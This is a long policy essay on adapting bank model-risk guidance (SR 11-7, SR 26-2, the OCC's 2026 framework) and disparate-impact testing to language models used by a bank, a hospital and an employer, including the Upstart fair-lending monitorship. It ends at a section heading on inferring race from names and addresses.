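# Applying Risk-Management and Bias-Testing Practices from Finance, Health and Employment to the Governance of AI Models

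## What regulated sectors require and why AI governance looks to them

Banks, makers of medical devices and employers use statistical models and standardized tests to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. In the United States, each of these sectors has had rules for decades about how organizations must check such tools before relying on them. Some also govern what happens when a tool treats groups of people differently. Governments have had far less time to develop rules for AI models, and some researchers and officials have proposed applying the older rules to them.

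The older rules are of two kinds. Risk governance determines who in an organization may use a model, what checks must come first and who monitors the model afterwards. Bias testing involves measuring whether a model's results differ between groups, such as men and women, and judging whether the organization can justify the difference. An organization can do one well and the other badly. A credit model may predict defaults accurately but reject a much larger share of Black applicants than white applicants, while a model that approves both groups at the same rate may have no ability to predict defaults.

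### What risk governance asks for

The best-known form of risk governance comes from guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011 and replaced in 2026. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, so even a sound model is a risk when applied to the wrong problem. The 2008 financial crisis motivated the regulators. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the banks' principles to safety engineering, cites a Bank of England review that attributed the crisis partly to misplaced trust in complex models that failed to account for rare, extreme events.

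*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) compares the requirements of several sectors, which resemble each other. The 2011 guidance called for banks to show that a model rested on sound concepts, have independent staff validate it (partly by comparing its predictions with later outcomes), document it well enough for an outsider to replicate it, and keep monitoring it. State insurance regulators ask insurers for a written AI program and records of where their data came from. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices for a stated purpose, and the principles for machine learning in these devices call for representative data, independent test sets, performance information for users, and monitoring once the device is on the market.

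Financial firms usually divide risk management among several groups. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the "three lines of defence" in guidance from Australia's financial regulator. The managers who run a business line own its risks. A separate group of risk specialists reviews and challenges them. A third group reports to the board every year on whether everyone followed the framework, and every three years on whether the framework itself is adequate.

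### One model, three deployers

Suppose one company trains a large language model and three organizations use it. A bank uses it to draft credit memos, which describe a borrower's finances for the people deciding on a loan. A hospital uses it to summarize patients' records for doctors. An employer uses it to rank job applicants by their résumés.

This is a foundation model, which means that the company that trained and released it (the developer) used broad data, and people can put the model to many uses that the developer did not specify. The bank, the hospital and the employer are deployers, because each puts the model to a particular use. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) anyone can download, run and alter. If the hospital downloads such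 a model and trains it further on its own records, the developer may never find out, and the developer's earlier tests will have covered a somewhat different model.

Neither the developer of a model nor the organization that uses it knows enough to assess its risks alone. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that organizations often license or acquire foundation models instead of building them, and that sellers often withhold how they made a model and checked it for risks. Developers usually do not disclose the training data. A bank that licenses a model therefore has only the developer's documentation and public benchmarks, which are far from enough for an outsider to replicate the model. The developer, meanwhile, has never seen the bank's borrowers or the instructions an employer wrote for ranking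 résumés.

*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) examines who should be held responsible for a biased result by testing pruning, which removes parts of a trained network in the hope of removing its biases. It finds that biases are often tied to a particular domain, such as financial decisions, so a general fix does little good. It concludes that the law should mainly target deployers, who can find the sources of bias in their own setting, unless they give the developer data from their use of the model. That is a reasonable inference about who can repair a model, but it does not settle who should pay if nobody repairs it.

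American courts are considering that second question in a case against Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), applicants allege that Workday's AI screening tools have a disparate impact by race and age, among other grounds. The paper treats the case as a test of the "neutral vendor", a seller who claims only to make tools. The court has conditionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, describing the use of the screening tools as a "unified policy", and has ordered Workday to produce a list of employers that used certain AI features. Workday's product is made for hiring, however, so the developer of a general language model could more plausibly claim not to know what its customers did.

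### Overseeing a use and overseeing a model

Sector regulators mostly oversee how models are used. A bank examiner looks at what the bank does with a model, and an employment court looks at how a particular employer selected people for a particular job. This worked because, until recently, developers built each model for one problem, with data collected for that problem. Overseeing the use therefore also meant overseeing the model, since "model and use were effectively one and the same," as Piorkowski and colleagues put it. Foundation models are less closely tied to a particular use.

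An agency would find it hard to judge the language model's risks before anyone has chosen a use for it. Fry draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who hold that any risk-based regulator has to do five things: define to whom or what the risk exists, decide how much of it is tolerable, assess it, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to regulatory resources. The first two are manageable for the employer's ranking tool, because the people at risk are the applicants and an employment lawyer can say roughly what a court will tolerate. For a newly trained model, the agency would have to guess at both. Even a measured error rate means little without a known use. Piorkowski and colleagues note that a model that seldom writes a false summary may be fine for film reviews but dangerous for legal contracts. In the hospital, a false summary could leave out a drug allergy.

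Checks on the model itself are still useful. The same paper divides a deployment into six parts (the broad domain, the specific use, its context, the data, the model and the prompt) and argues that each carries its own risks. A model's tendency to invent facts is present whether a bank or a hospital uses it, so one good measurement can serve both, and repeating it at every deployer wastes money. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends spending more on risk assessment for such models because they may be used in so many applications. A flaw in a shared language model affects borrowers, patients and job applicants, while a flaw in a bank's own scorecard affects only that bank's customers.

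The European Union's AI Act tries to regulate both specific uses of AI and general-purpose models. In Fry's account, it sorts systems by what they do and counts employment and essential private services among the high-risk uses. Providers, who develop a system and bring it to market, must complete a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into service and repeat it after a substantial change. Deployers must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The high-risk rules still can't apply until someone knows how a system will be used. This is the central difficulty in moving sector practices to foundation models, because those practices assume a known use, and some of the oversight people want for AI would have to happen before there is one.

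### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The questions in bias testing come from discrimination law, which has two main theories in the United States. One, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, prohibits an employer from refusing to hire someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant wins by showing that the characteristic was a motivating factor, even if other factors played a part. An employer who instructs a language model to prefer male applicants is engaging in disparate treatment.

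Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized the theory in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case in which an employer's diploma and aptitude test requirements disproportionately kept Black employees out of better-paid jobs. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The legal test has three steps, which the ranking tool can illustrate.

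Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews the 48 people the model ranks highest, 30 men and 18 women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6. Under a long-standing rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a reason for scrutiny. The applicants must show that a particular employment practice, here the ranking, caused the disparity. The employer must then show that the ranking is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

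Algorithms have made this last step more important. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), practitioners can often build a large set of equally accurate models and choose the one with the least disparate impact. An employer who rents a language model cannot rebuild it, but can rewrite the instructions, drop a criterion or try a competitor's model, and each variant takes little effort to test. The employer may not add points to women's scores, because Title VII prohibits adjusting the results of employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The *AI RMF Playbook*, a guide to managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, warns more generally that debiasing methods that use demographic data can be in tension with the ban on disparate treatment.

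*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that the test has limited reach when the tool is a language model, because a claim needs an identifiable practice and generative AI offers none. This seems too pessimistic for the ranking tool. Title VII lets a court analyze a whole decision process as one practice when its elements cannot be separated, and a ranked list of applicants is easy to identify anyway. The objection is stronger for the hospital, where no single summary grants or denies anyone anything. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It explains that existing doctrine covers a model that screens résumés and decides who gets an interview, but that many applications make no such allocation and would need new rules. The credit memo falls in between, because a person reads it and then decides.

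In 2026 the federal government retreated from disparate impact. On June 9 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers into racial discrimination. Under the opinion's version of the test, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Applicants must prove causation and also identify an equally effective alternative, which the statute treats as a second way to win rather than a requirement. For credit, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reported that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, which took effect on July 21, removed disparate impact from the main lending-discrimination regulation. In the fall, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate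 Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests had gone to the White House. On December 9, SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported that the commission had approved the final rule.

The statute itself has not changed. De Kervor and Levine (2026), lawyers who are sharply critical of the administration, stress that applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII in federal court, and that states including New York, California and Illinois recognize such claims under their own employment laws. Hospitals that receive federal funds are covered by Title VI of the same act, but since a 2001 Supreme Court decision only federal agencies can enforce its rules on discriminatory effects, and several agencies have been repealing theirs.

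### The case for borrowing

Murray (2025), in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, complained that AI companies were developing their safety practices in isolation. He found their new names for risk assessment, such as "red-teaming", merely confusing, and worried more about precautions that bore little relation to the size of the risk. He would adopt finance's practice of making one person, the risk owner, responsible for each type of risk and having all the owners meet regularly as a committee. He would also adopt large companies' general practice of using both internal and external auditors.

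Writers on bank practice tend to agree that it would work in other sectors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* states that "nothing in the discipline is intrinsically financial," and *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) calls the banks' frameworks a useful reference for language models in any sector. NIST has already borrowed from bank practice. Its playbook cites the 2011 bank guidance and recommends an inventory of AI systems, which it describes as a common element of traditional model risk management. A hospital with such an inventory could at least identify which version of the language model its doctors are using and when the model last changed.

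Borrowing these practices also lets AI governance use existing expertise and legal authority. Banks already employ model validators, and large employers can call on psychologists who know how to check a hiring test. A bank supervisor doesn't need a new AI law to ask how a bank produces its credit memos. The argument from existing authority is weaker than it was two years ago, though, at least for bias. According to de Kervor and Levine, the EEOC closed its pending disparate-impact charges in September 2025 and has removed its 2023 guidance on AI from its website. The long use of these procedures also shows only that organizations can carry them out, not that the procedures prevent bad decisions.

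### The case against

Those who doubt that these practices transfer easily to AI point to the nature of the models. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* describes a "stark" mismatch between language models and the requirements for banks, insurers and device makers, and questions how anyone could validate a model trained on the written internet. Replication is also difficult, since the same request can produce a different credit memo each time. The paper recommends keeping the requirements and using another kind of model for consequential numerical work. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* offers a partial answer to the replication problem. It proposes studying the distribution of a model's responses to a request, then changing the request's meaning in a controlled way and measuring how the distribution shifts. A bank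 could use this method to learn how stable its memos are, but not whether they are right.

A second problem is that AI models change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that banks largely assume a validated model stays stable between periodic reviews. A developer that serves the model from its own computers may replace it a month after the bank has finished validating it, although a bank running an open-weight copy can freeze the version it tested. Murray agrees that AI changes quickly and adds that its risks are unusually broad and often involve an adversary. Even an ordinary applicant who wants the job can be an adversary to the employer's tool, by planting instructions in the résumé it reads. Murray thinks each of these traits has a parallel in some other field. For adversaries he looks to cybersecurity, which has a framework for assessing the attacker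 and the defenses separately.

Practices borrowed from these sectors help less when ground truth is weak. A lender can eventually compare its forecast with whether the borrower repaid, but two good doctors will summarize the same record differently, and no later event reveals which summary was correct. Fry goes further and argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties whose probability and impact nobody can calculate, so sorting them into risk classes gives a false impression of measurement. This seems right for the largest and least familiar harms, but it is much less persuasive for the tool that ranks job applicants, because anyone with their data can count who got an interview.

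Sectors also differ in who is harmed by a model's errors. Bank model-risk rules were developed for institutions that bear the cost of their own models' errors, and a bank that trusts a bad credit memo may lose the loan. An employer loses little when a model passes over a good applicant, who will probably never find out why. Discrimination law gives that applicant a claim if the error is tied to a protected characteristic. Murray gives a more extreme example, a terrorist who uses an AI system to develop a biological weapon, where the harm falls on society and not on the developer. For harms of that kind, he would have AI companies learn from environmental risk assessment instead of from banks.

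## Model risk management in banks

Three federal agencies tell American banks how to manage the risks of their models: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. From 2011 to 2026, their main document was SR 11-7, named after the number of a Federal Reserve letter. Its replacement, SR 26-2, is shorter and more permissive, and does not cover generative AI.

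### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The OCC had guidance on credit-scoring models as early as 1997, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). After the financial crisis, the OCC and the Federal Reserve worked together on guidance for models of every kind, which both agencies issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. This guidance, known as SR 11-7, called for sound concepts, independent validation, documentation, monitoring, an inventory of all the bank's models, checks on models bought from outside firms, and oversight by the board. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, which means critical review by people who know enough to find a model's faults and have the independence and standing to get them fixed.

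The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. It keeps most of the older vocabulary but applies it to fewer banks and models. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank may still need it if it relies heavily on complex models or does business that community banks usually don't. The OCC had already started loosening its approach in 2025, when it told community banks they didn't have to validate their models every year.

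The definition of a model is also narrower. The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The new one covers only "complex" methods and expressly excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Model risk now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. On a literal reading, a model that wrongly rejects good borrowers creates model risk only if the bank loses money as a result. Other laws, including the fair-lending rules, protect those borrowers, but a validator who follows SR 26-2 alone has less reason to look for harm to them.

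The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they can still act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore no longer object merely because a bank has no model inventory, but must show that the lack of one contributed to an unsafe or unsound practice or a violation of law.

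In 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule on unsafe or unsound practices that has made it harder for examiners to show that a bank is engaging in them. According to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*, examiners must rely on objective facts and explain the basis for a finding, although the threshold for acting falls as the risk rises. For a language model, most of the objective facts would come from the bank's own tests, so examiners have little to cite if the bank does little testing. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had asked regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

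Footnote 3 is the part of SR 26-2 that matters most for AI governance. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. Banks are left to use their general risk-management practices to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argued that banks still have to face the risks of generative AI even if the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance.

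The line is hard to draw in practice. A bank could ask a language model to read a borrower's accounts and estimate the probability of default. That estimate is quantitative and might affect the loan more than any scorecard, yet the footnote excludes the model that produced it. If the bank then feeds the estimate into an ordinary scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard, and validators should examine the quality of its inputs. They would therefore have to assess the language model, at least as a source of data.

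SR 26-2 is the most developed procedure banks have, so it is still worth considering what would happen if a bank voluntarily applied it to the language model that drafts its credit memos.

### Inventory and materiality

A bank starts with an inventory of the models it is using or developing, including enough information about each one to understand its risks. A language model needs a separate entry for each use, because the same model may draft credit memos, answer customers' questions and summarize fraud alerts, and these uses can fail in different ways. Each entry should record the model version, the instructions it receives, the documents it can read and the person responsible. The bank also has to find uses nobody reported, such as a feature that a software supplier switched on in an update.

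The agencies also ask banks to consider aggregate risk, including the risk from several models that depend on the same data or methods. This suits language models well, because if one vendor's model supports a dozen activities, a single bad update can damage all of them at once. An inventory lets the bank see that risk in advance.

The bank next decides how much attention each model deserves. SR 26-2 separates a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data quality. Materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to business decisions, which a bank can often measure by the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is the importance of the model's task, which is a matter of judgment, and models that serve a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk rank high. A complex model used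 for a trivial task may need only occasional monitoring, while a material model warrants rigorous review.

A language model has high inherent risk almost by definition, so how much oversight each use needs depends mostly on materiality. If the model drafts the staff newsletter, the bank can simply record the use. If it drafts memos for $5 billion of commercial loans, the purpose is important, and the exposure could be anything from slight to very large, depending on how much loan officers rely on the memos. In the first month, officers may reread every borrower's file. A year later, after hundreds of good memos, they may read only the memo. The model is then far more material, even if the software and the size of the portfolio haven't changed. A bank that measured exposure only by portfolio size would miss this. To track reliance, it could record how often officers open the underlying file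 or change a draft.

### Effective challenge

Under SR 26-2, effective challenge comes from experts who can criticize a model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing in the organization to bring about changes. The agencies now put less weight on where those experts sit in the organization chart and say that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review. This is a sensible concession to small banks, which may have only two people who understand a model, but it also makes independence easier to neglect.

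A bank's validator can insist that developers remove a variable from a scorecard the bank built itself, but cannot make the company that trained a licensed language model change it. The bank's experts can still control how the model is used by rewriting its instructions, restricting the documents it reads, requiring a second check or refusing the use altogether. They are often well qualified to do this, since an experienced credit analyst will notice a misleading memo sooner than a machine-learning engineer would.

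A bank can therefore have effective challenge of how it uses a model even if no one has effectively challenged the model itself. A very large customer might persuade the developer to fix a fault, but most banks can only switch to another developer. Effective challenge of the model would have to come from someone with authority inside or over the developer, which is part of the reasoning behind proposals to place resident examiners at AI companies.

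### Conceptual soundness without a theory

Validation normally comes before a model's first use, although the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before it is validated, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The three components of validation are conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and its developers' choices. In a scorecard, they can check that a higher ratio of debt to income lowers an applicant's score, as they would expect from economic theory. If a higher ratio raises the score, something is probably wrong, even if the model fits past data well.

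No comparable theory exists for a language model's credit memo. Engineers can explain how training adjusts the model's parameters to predict text, but that doesn't imply that the model will summarize a company's cash flow correctly. SR 26-2 allows for models whose theory is hard to evaluate, and suggests interpretability measures (ways of finding out which inputs or internal features drive an output) or comparison with other models. But an interpretability method may show that the model attended to the right page of the accounts without showing that it interpreted the page correctly, and two language models may agree on a wrong figure because they learned the same faulty pattern from similar training data.

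The bank can still assess the soundness of the system it has built around the model. Suppose that in one design the model receives 300 pages of accounts and writes a memo. In another, ordinary software calculates the financial ratios, the model writes sentences around them, and every factual statement must cite a line in the accounts. A validator can justify preferring the second design because the arithmetic no longer depends on the model and a reader can trace each claim. This can reasonably be called a judgment about conceptual soundness, but the validator can't tell from it whether the model will leave out an important fact.

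### Outcomes analysis of free text

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a scorecard gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default, and the bank can count how many do. A memo contains no single forecast to compare with events. The bank can see whether the loan was repaid, but the memo was only one influence on the officer who made the loan.

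Validators can instead check memos against the borrowers' files. Suppose they draw 200 memos at random, compare every factual statement with the source documents and find a serious error in six. The observed error rate is 3%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Even if they sampled 300 memos and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 100 seriously wrong memos a year at a bank that writes 10,000.

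Validators need a different test for omissions, because a memo can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. They can plant a known problem in a test file, such as a lawsuit mentioned in a note to the accounts, and count how many of the resulting memos mention it. They should run the model on each file several times, since it may include the lawsuit in one draft and omit it from the next.

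To find out whether the memos lead to worse loans, a bank could randomly assign some applications to memos drafted by the model and the rest to memos written by analysts, then compare defaults. This would provide the most convincing evidence, but it would also be the slowest method because the bank would have to wait for loans to go bad. If 2% of loans normally default, the bank would need roughly 3,800 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Few commercial lenders make that many comparable loans. For most banks, outcomes analysis of free text will mean checking facts and planting problems, with expert readers grading the rest. These methods measure the quality of the memos fairly well, but they hardly measure the quality of the resulting decisions.

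### Vendor models and new versions

The third component is ongoing monitoring, in which the bank checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. A vendor's language model may itself change. SR 26-2 recognizes that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank should understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, then monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for its purpose.

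A bank that licenses a language model can't do all of this without the training data. It also can't be sure that a published benchmark score reflects the model's ability, because the test questions may have been in that data. It can avoid this problem by testing the model on the bank's own confidential files, preferably recent ones that the developer could not have used.

The bank can validate how a particular version of the model behaves under the bank's own instructions and on its own work. SR 26-2 calls for banks to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments they make to customize a vendor's model, and these seem to include instructions and document searches. The validation result no longer applies once that version is replaced. If a full review takes two months and the vendor releases a new version every month, the bank will never be using the version it most recently validated.

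The bank would probably need to rely on its contract with the vendor as much as on testing. The contract could require notice of every change and give the bank the right to stay on the old version for, say, 90 days. The bank could keep a few hundred test files with known answers, run them automatically on each new version, and do a full review only if the results shift. It would also need another way to produce memos if the vendor withdrew the old version or the new one failed. A bank that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids version changes imposed by a vendor, but someone must then be responsible for any changes to the copy.

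### The OCC's examiner framework

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap left by footnote 3 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic systems in ordinary banking. In line with an executive order from the fall of 2026, the framework uses "super intelligence" to refer to the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. The name is misleading, because it doesn't mean that banks are using systems that surpass human beings. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of an AI system and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

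The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human review and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
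| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance; human review; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Model risk management is one of sixteen components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that some model risk management principles may be instructive for these systems. A bank may decide how often and how independently to review a system based on the consequences of failure, the variability of the outputs and the bank's reliance on models that a third party continuously updates. The framework therefore takes account of the difficulties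 with free text and vendor versions, but leaves each bank to find its own solution.

The OCC is more definite about how to rank uses by risk. It says a use's classification may depend on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has handed over and how much human oversight there is, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

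Suppose the simple agent's only rule is to move $25,000 from a reserve account whenever a customer's operating account falls below a set balance. One night a data feed fails and wrongly shows 400 accounts as empty. The agent sends 400 transfers, $10 million in all, before anyone arrives at work. A validator could have read and understood the whole program in five minutes. The drafting assistant is a language model that nobody fully understands. Suppose 5% of its drafts contain a serious error, and the employees who read them catch four errors in five. Then 1% of drafts still contain one after review, and each of those must mislead someone before the bank loses money.

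Neither system falls under SR 26-2. The agent is probably too simple, because it is rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, and footnote 3 excludes the language model. An examiner using the new framework can review both and would rightly start with the agent, whereas a classification based on complexity would have wrongly put the language model first.

The example depends on people reading the drafts carefully. Morrison Foerster's summary distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in. The agent's supervisor was on the loop but was asleep. The assistant's readers are in the loop, but if they start approving drafts without reading them, the share of serious errors that gets through rises from 1% back to 5%. The credit memo is also a harder case than the OCC's example, because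 it is an internal draft that helps decide who gets a loan. Its place in the ranking should depend on that decision, so a bank that classified it as "drafting" would underestimate it.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should tailor their work to how material each use of AI is and should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Even so, banks' compliance staff now know roughly what an examiner may ask about, and many will prepare for it.

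### State examiners and the promised federal request

State regulators acted before the OCC did. On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2026) announced a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The framework covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). Since nearly all US banks have less than $30 billion in assets, it may well reach more of them in practice than SR 26-2 does.

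The federal agencies promised in April to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence from banks and the public, often before writing new guidance. It is not clear whether they have issued this one. The OCC's November framework does not replace it, because the framework instructs only that agency's examiners. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) covers a state regulator's December inquiry about AI agents that deal with consumers of financial services, which does not replace the federal request either.

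Opinions differ on whether banks need new federal rules. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need. State attorneys general want Congress to act. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), they are pushing in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. Harker seems right that the existing methods are usable, since most of the steps above can be adapted to a credit memo. But an examiner who can't criticize a bank for skipping those steps has to rely on the bank to see their value.

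### Has it prevented failures?

There is surprisingly little evidence on how many errors or losses model risk management prevents. The agencies attribute the 2026 revision to supervisory experience and industry feedback, but give no figures for errors caught or losses avoided. Prevented failures are also hard to count, because when a validator rejects a bad model, nobody learns how much the bank would have lost by using it.

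Some well-known failures happened at banks that had the procedure in place. In January 2012, nine months after the agencies issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new value-at-risk model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives. Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day. The new model roughly halved the reported risk. The portfolio then lost about $6 billion. The bank's internal investigation, published in 2013, found that employees ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the modeler had intended, which understated the market's volatility.

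Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank's models had shown interest-rate risk above its own limits. In 2022 management changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which improved the reported figures without reducing the risk. Managers were able to alter a model whose results were inconvenient for them, which effective challenge is supposed to prevent.

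These cases show that a bank can have reviewers and still get a disastrous result, especially when the reviewers lack the standing to resist a business line. They don't show that the procedure is useless, because large banks run hundreds or thousands of models and the ones that work don't make the news. The JPMorgan case also suggests some caution about excluding spreadsheet arithmetic from the definition of a model. The value-at-risk model would still be covered today, but its worst mistake was in the sort of calculation that looks too simple to check.

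Researchers could get better evidence by comparing forecasting errors at FDIC-supervised banks with those at similar national banks before and after 2017, when the FDIC adopted SR 11-7, six years after the other two agencies. In a few years, they could also compare banks above and below the $30 billion line, although the difference may be small if both groups keep their old practices.

### The cost of delay

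Bankers and some regulators object that validation delays useful models. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favors lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, July 2026). If a new model would stop $50,000 of fraud a week, a six-month review would cost the bank $1.3 million in preventable fraud. The OCC makes a similar case for adoption, listing better fraud detection and wider access to financial services among the possible benefits of AI.

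Banks can also do more paperwork than a model's risk justifies. A voluntary framework for financial firms, adapted from NIST's guide to managing AI risk, contains 230 controls, according to Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). The controls are meant to scale with the size of the firm, and each firm can find a starting point by answering a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. A community bank would waste time if it worked through all 230 controls for an AI tool that helps with newsletters.

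This is a good objection to treating every model alike, which SR 11-7 did not require and SR 26-2 discourages. A bank can approve the newsletter assistant in an afternoon. It can try the fraud model on 5% of its transactions while validators finish their work, which provides some of the benefit sooner and gives the validators the outcome data they need. The objection is much weaker for the credit memos. Analysts can already write them, so waiting only loses the bank some efficiency, while a hurried launch could repeat an undetected flaw across thousands of loans.

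## Fair-lending tests of credit models

In a fair-lending test, a lender measures how a credit model's results differ between groups of applicants and looks for another model that would reduce the difference. Many American lenders run these tests but keep the results private. The most detailed public case involves Upstart, an online lender that let a civil rights law firm examine its model under an agreement signed in 2020.

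### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart assesses applicants for consumer loans on behalf of banks and investors. Its machine-learning model uses ordinary credit records and less usual information, such as where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the law firm's four public reports, Upstart had already changed its use of education data before any testing began. It had switched from grouping colleges by average SAT and ACT scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment that made minority-serving colleges equal to the others on average.

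The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which the fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center signed with Upstart, made Relman Colfax the independent monitor. Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million, and the monitor's pay could not depend on its conclusions. The monitor had final say over its reports but could not publish Upstart's specific test results. Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. In return, the two groups promised not to sue over the platform while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and regain the right to sue, but could not ask a court to enforce it. By the banks' standard of effective challenge, the monitor had the expertise and independence but lacked the power to force a change.

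Upstart was already testing its model for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In 2020 the CFPB had given the company a "no-action letter", which protected its algorithm from fair-lending charges on condition that Upstart test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models. The CFPB later ended the arrangement at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its models.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

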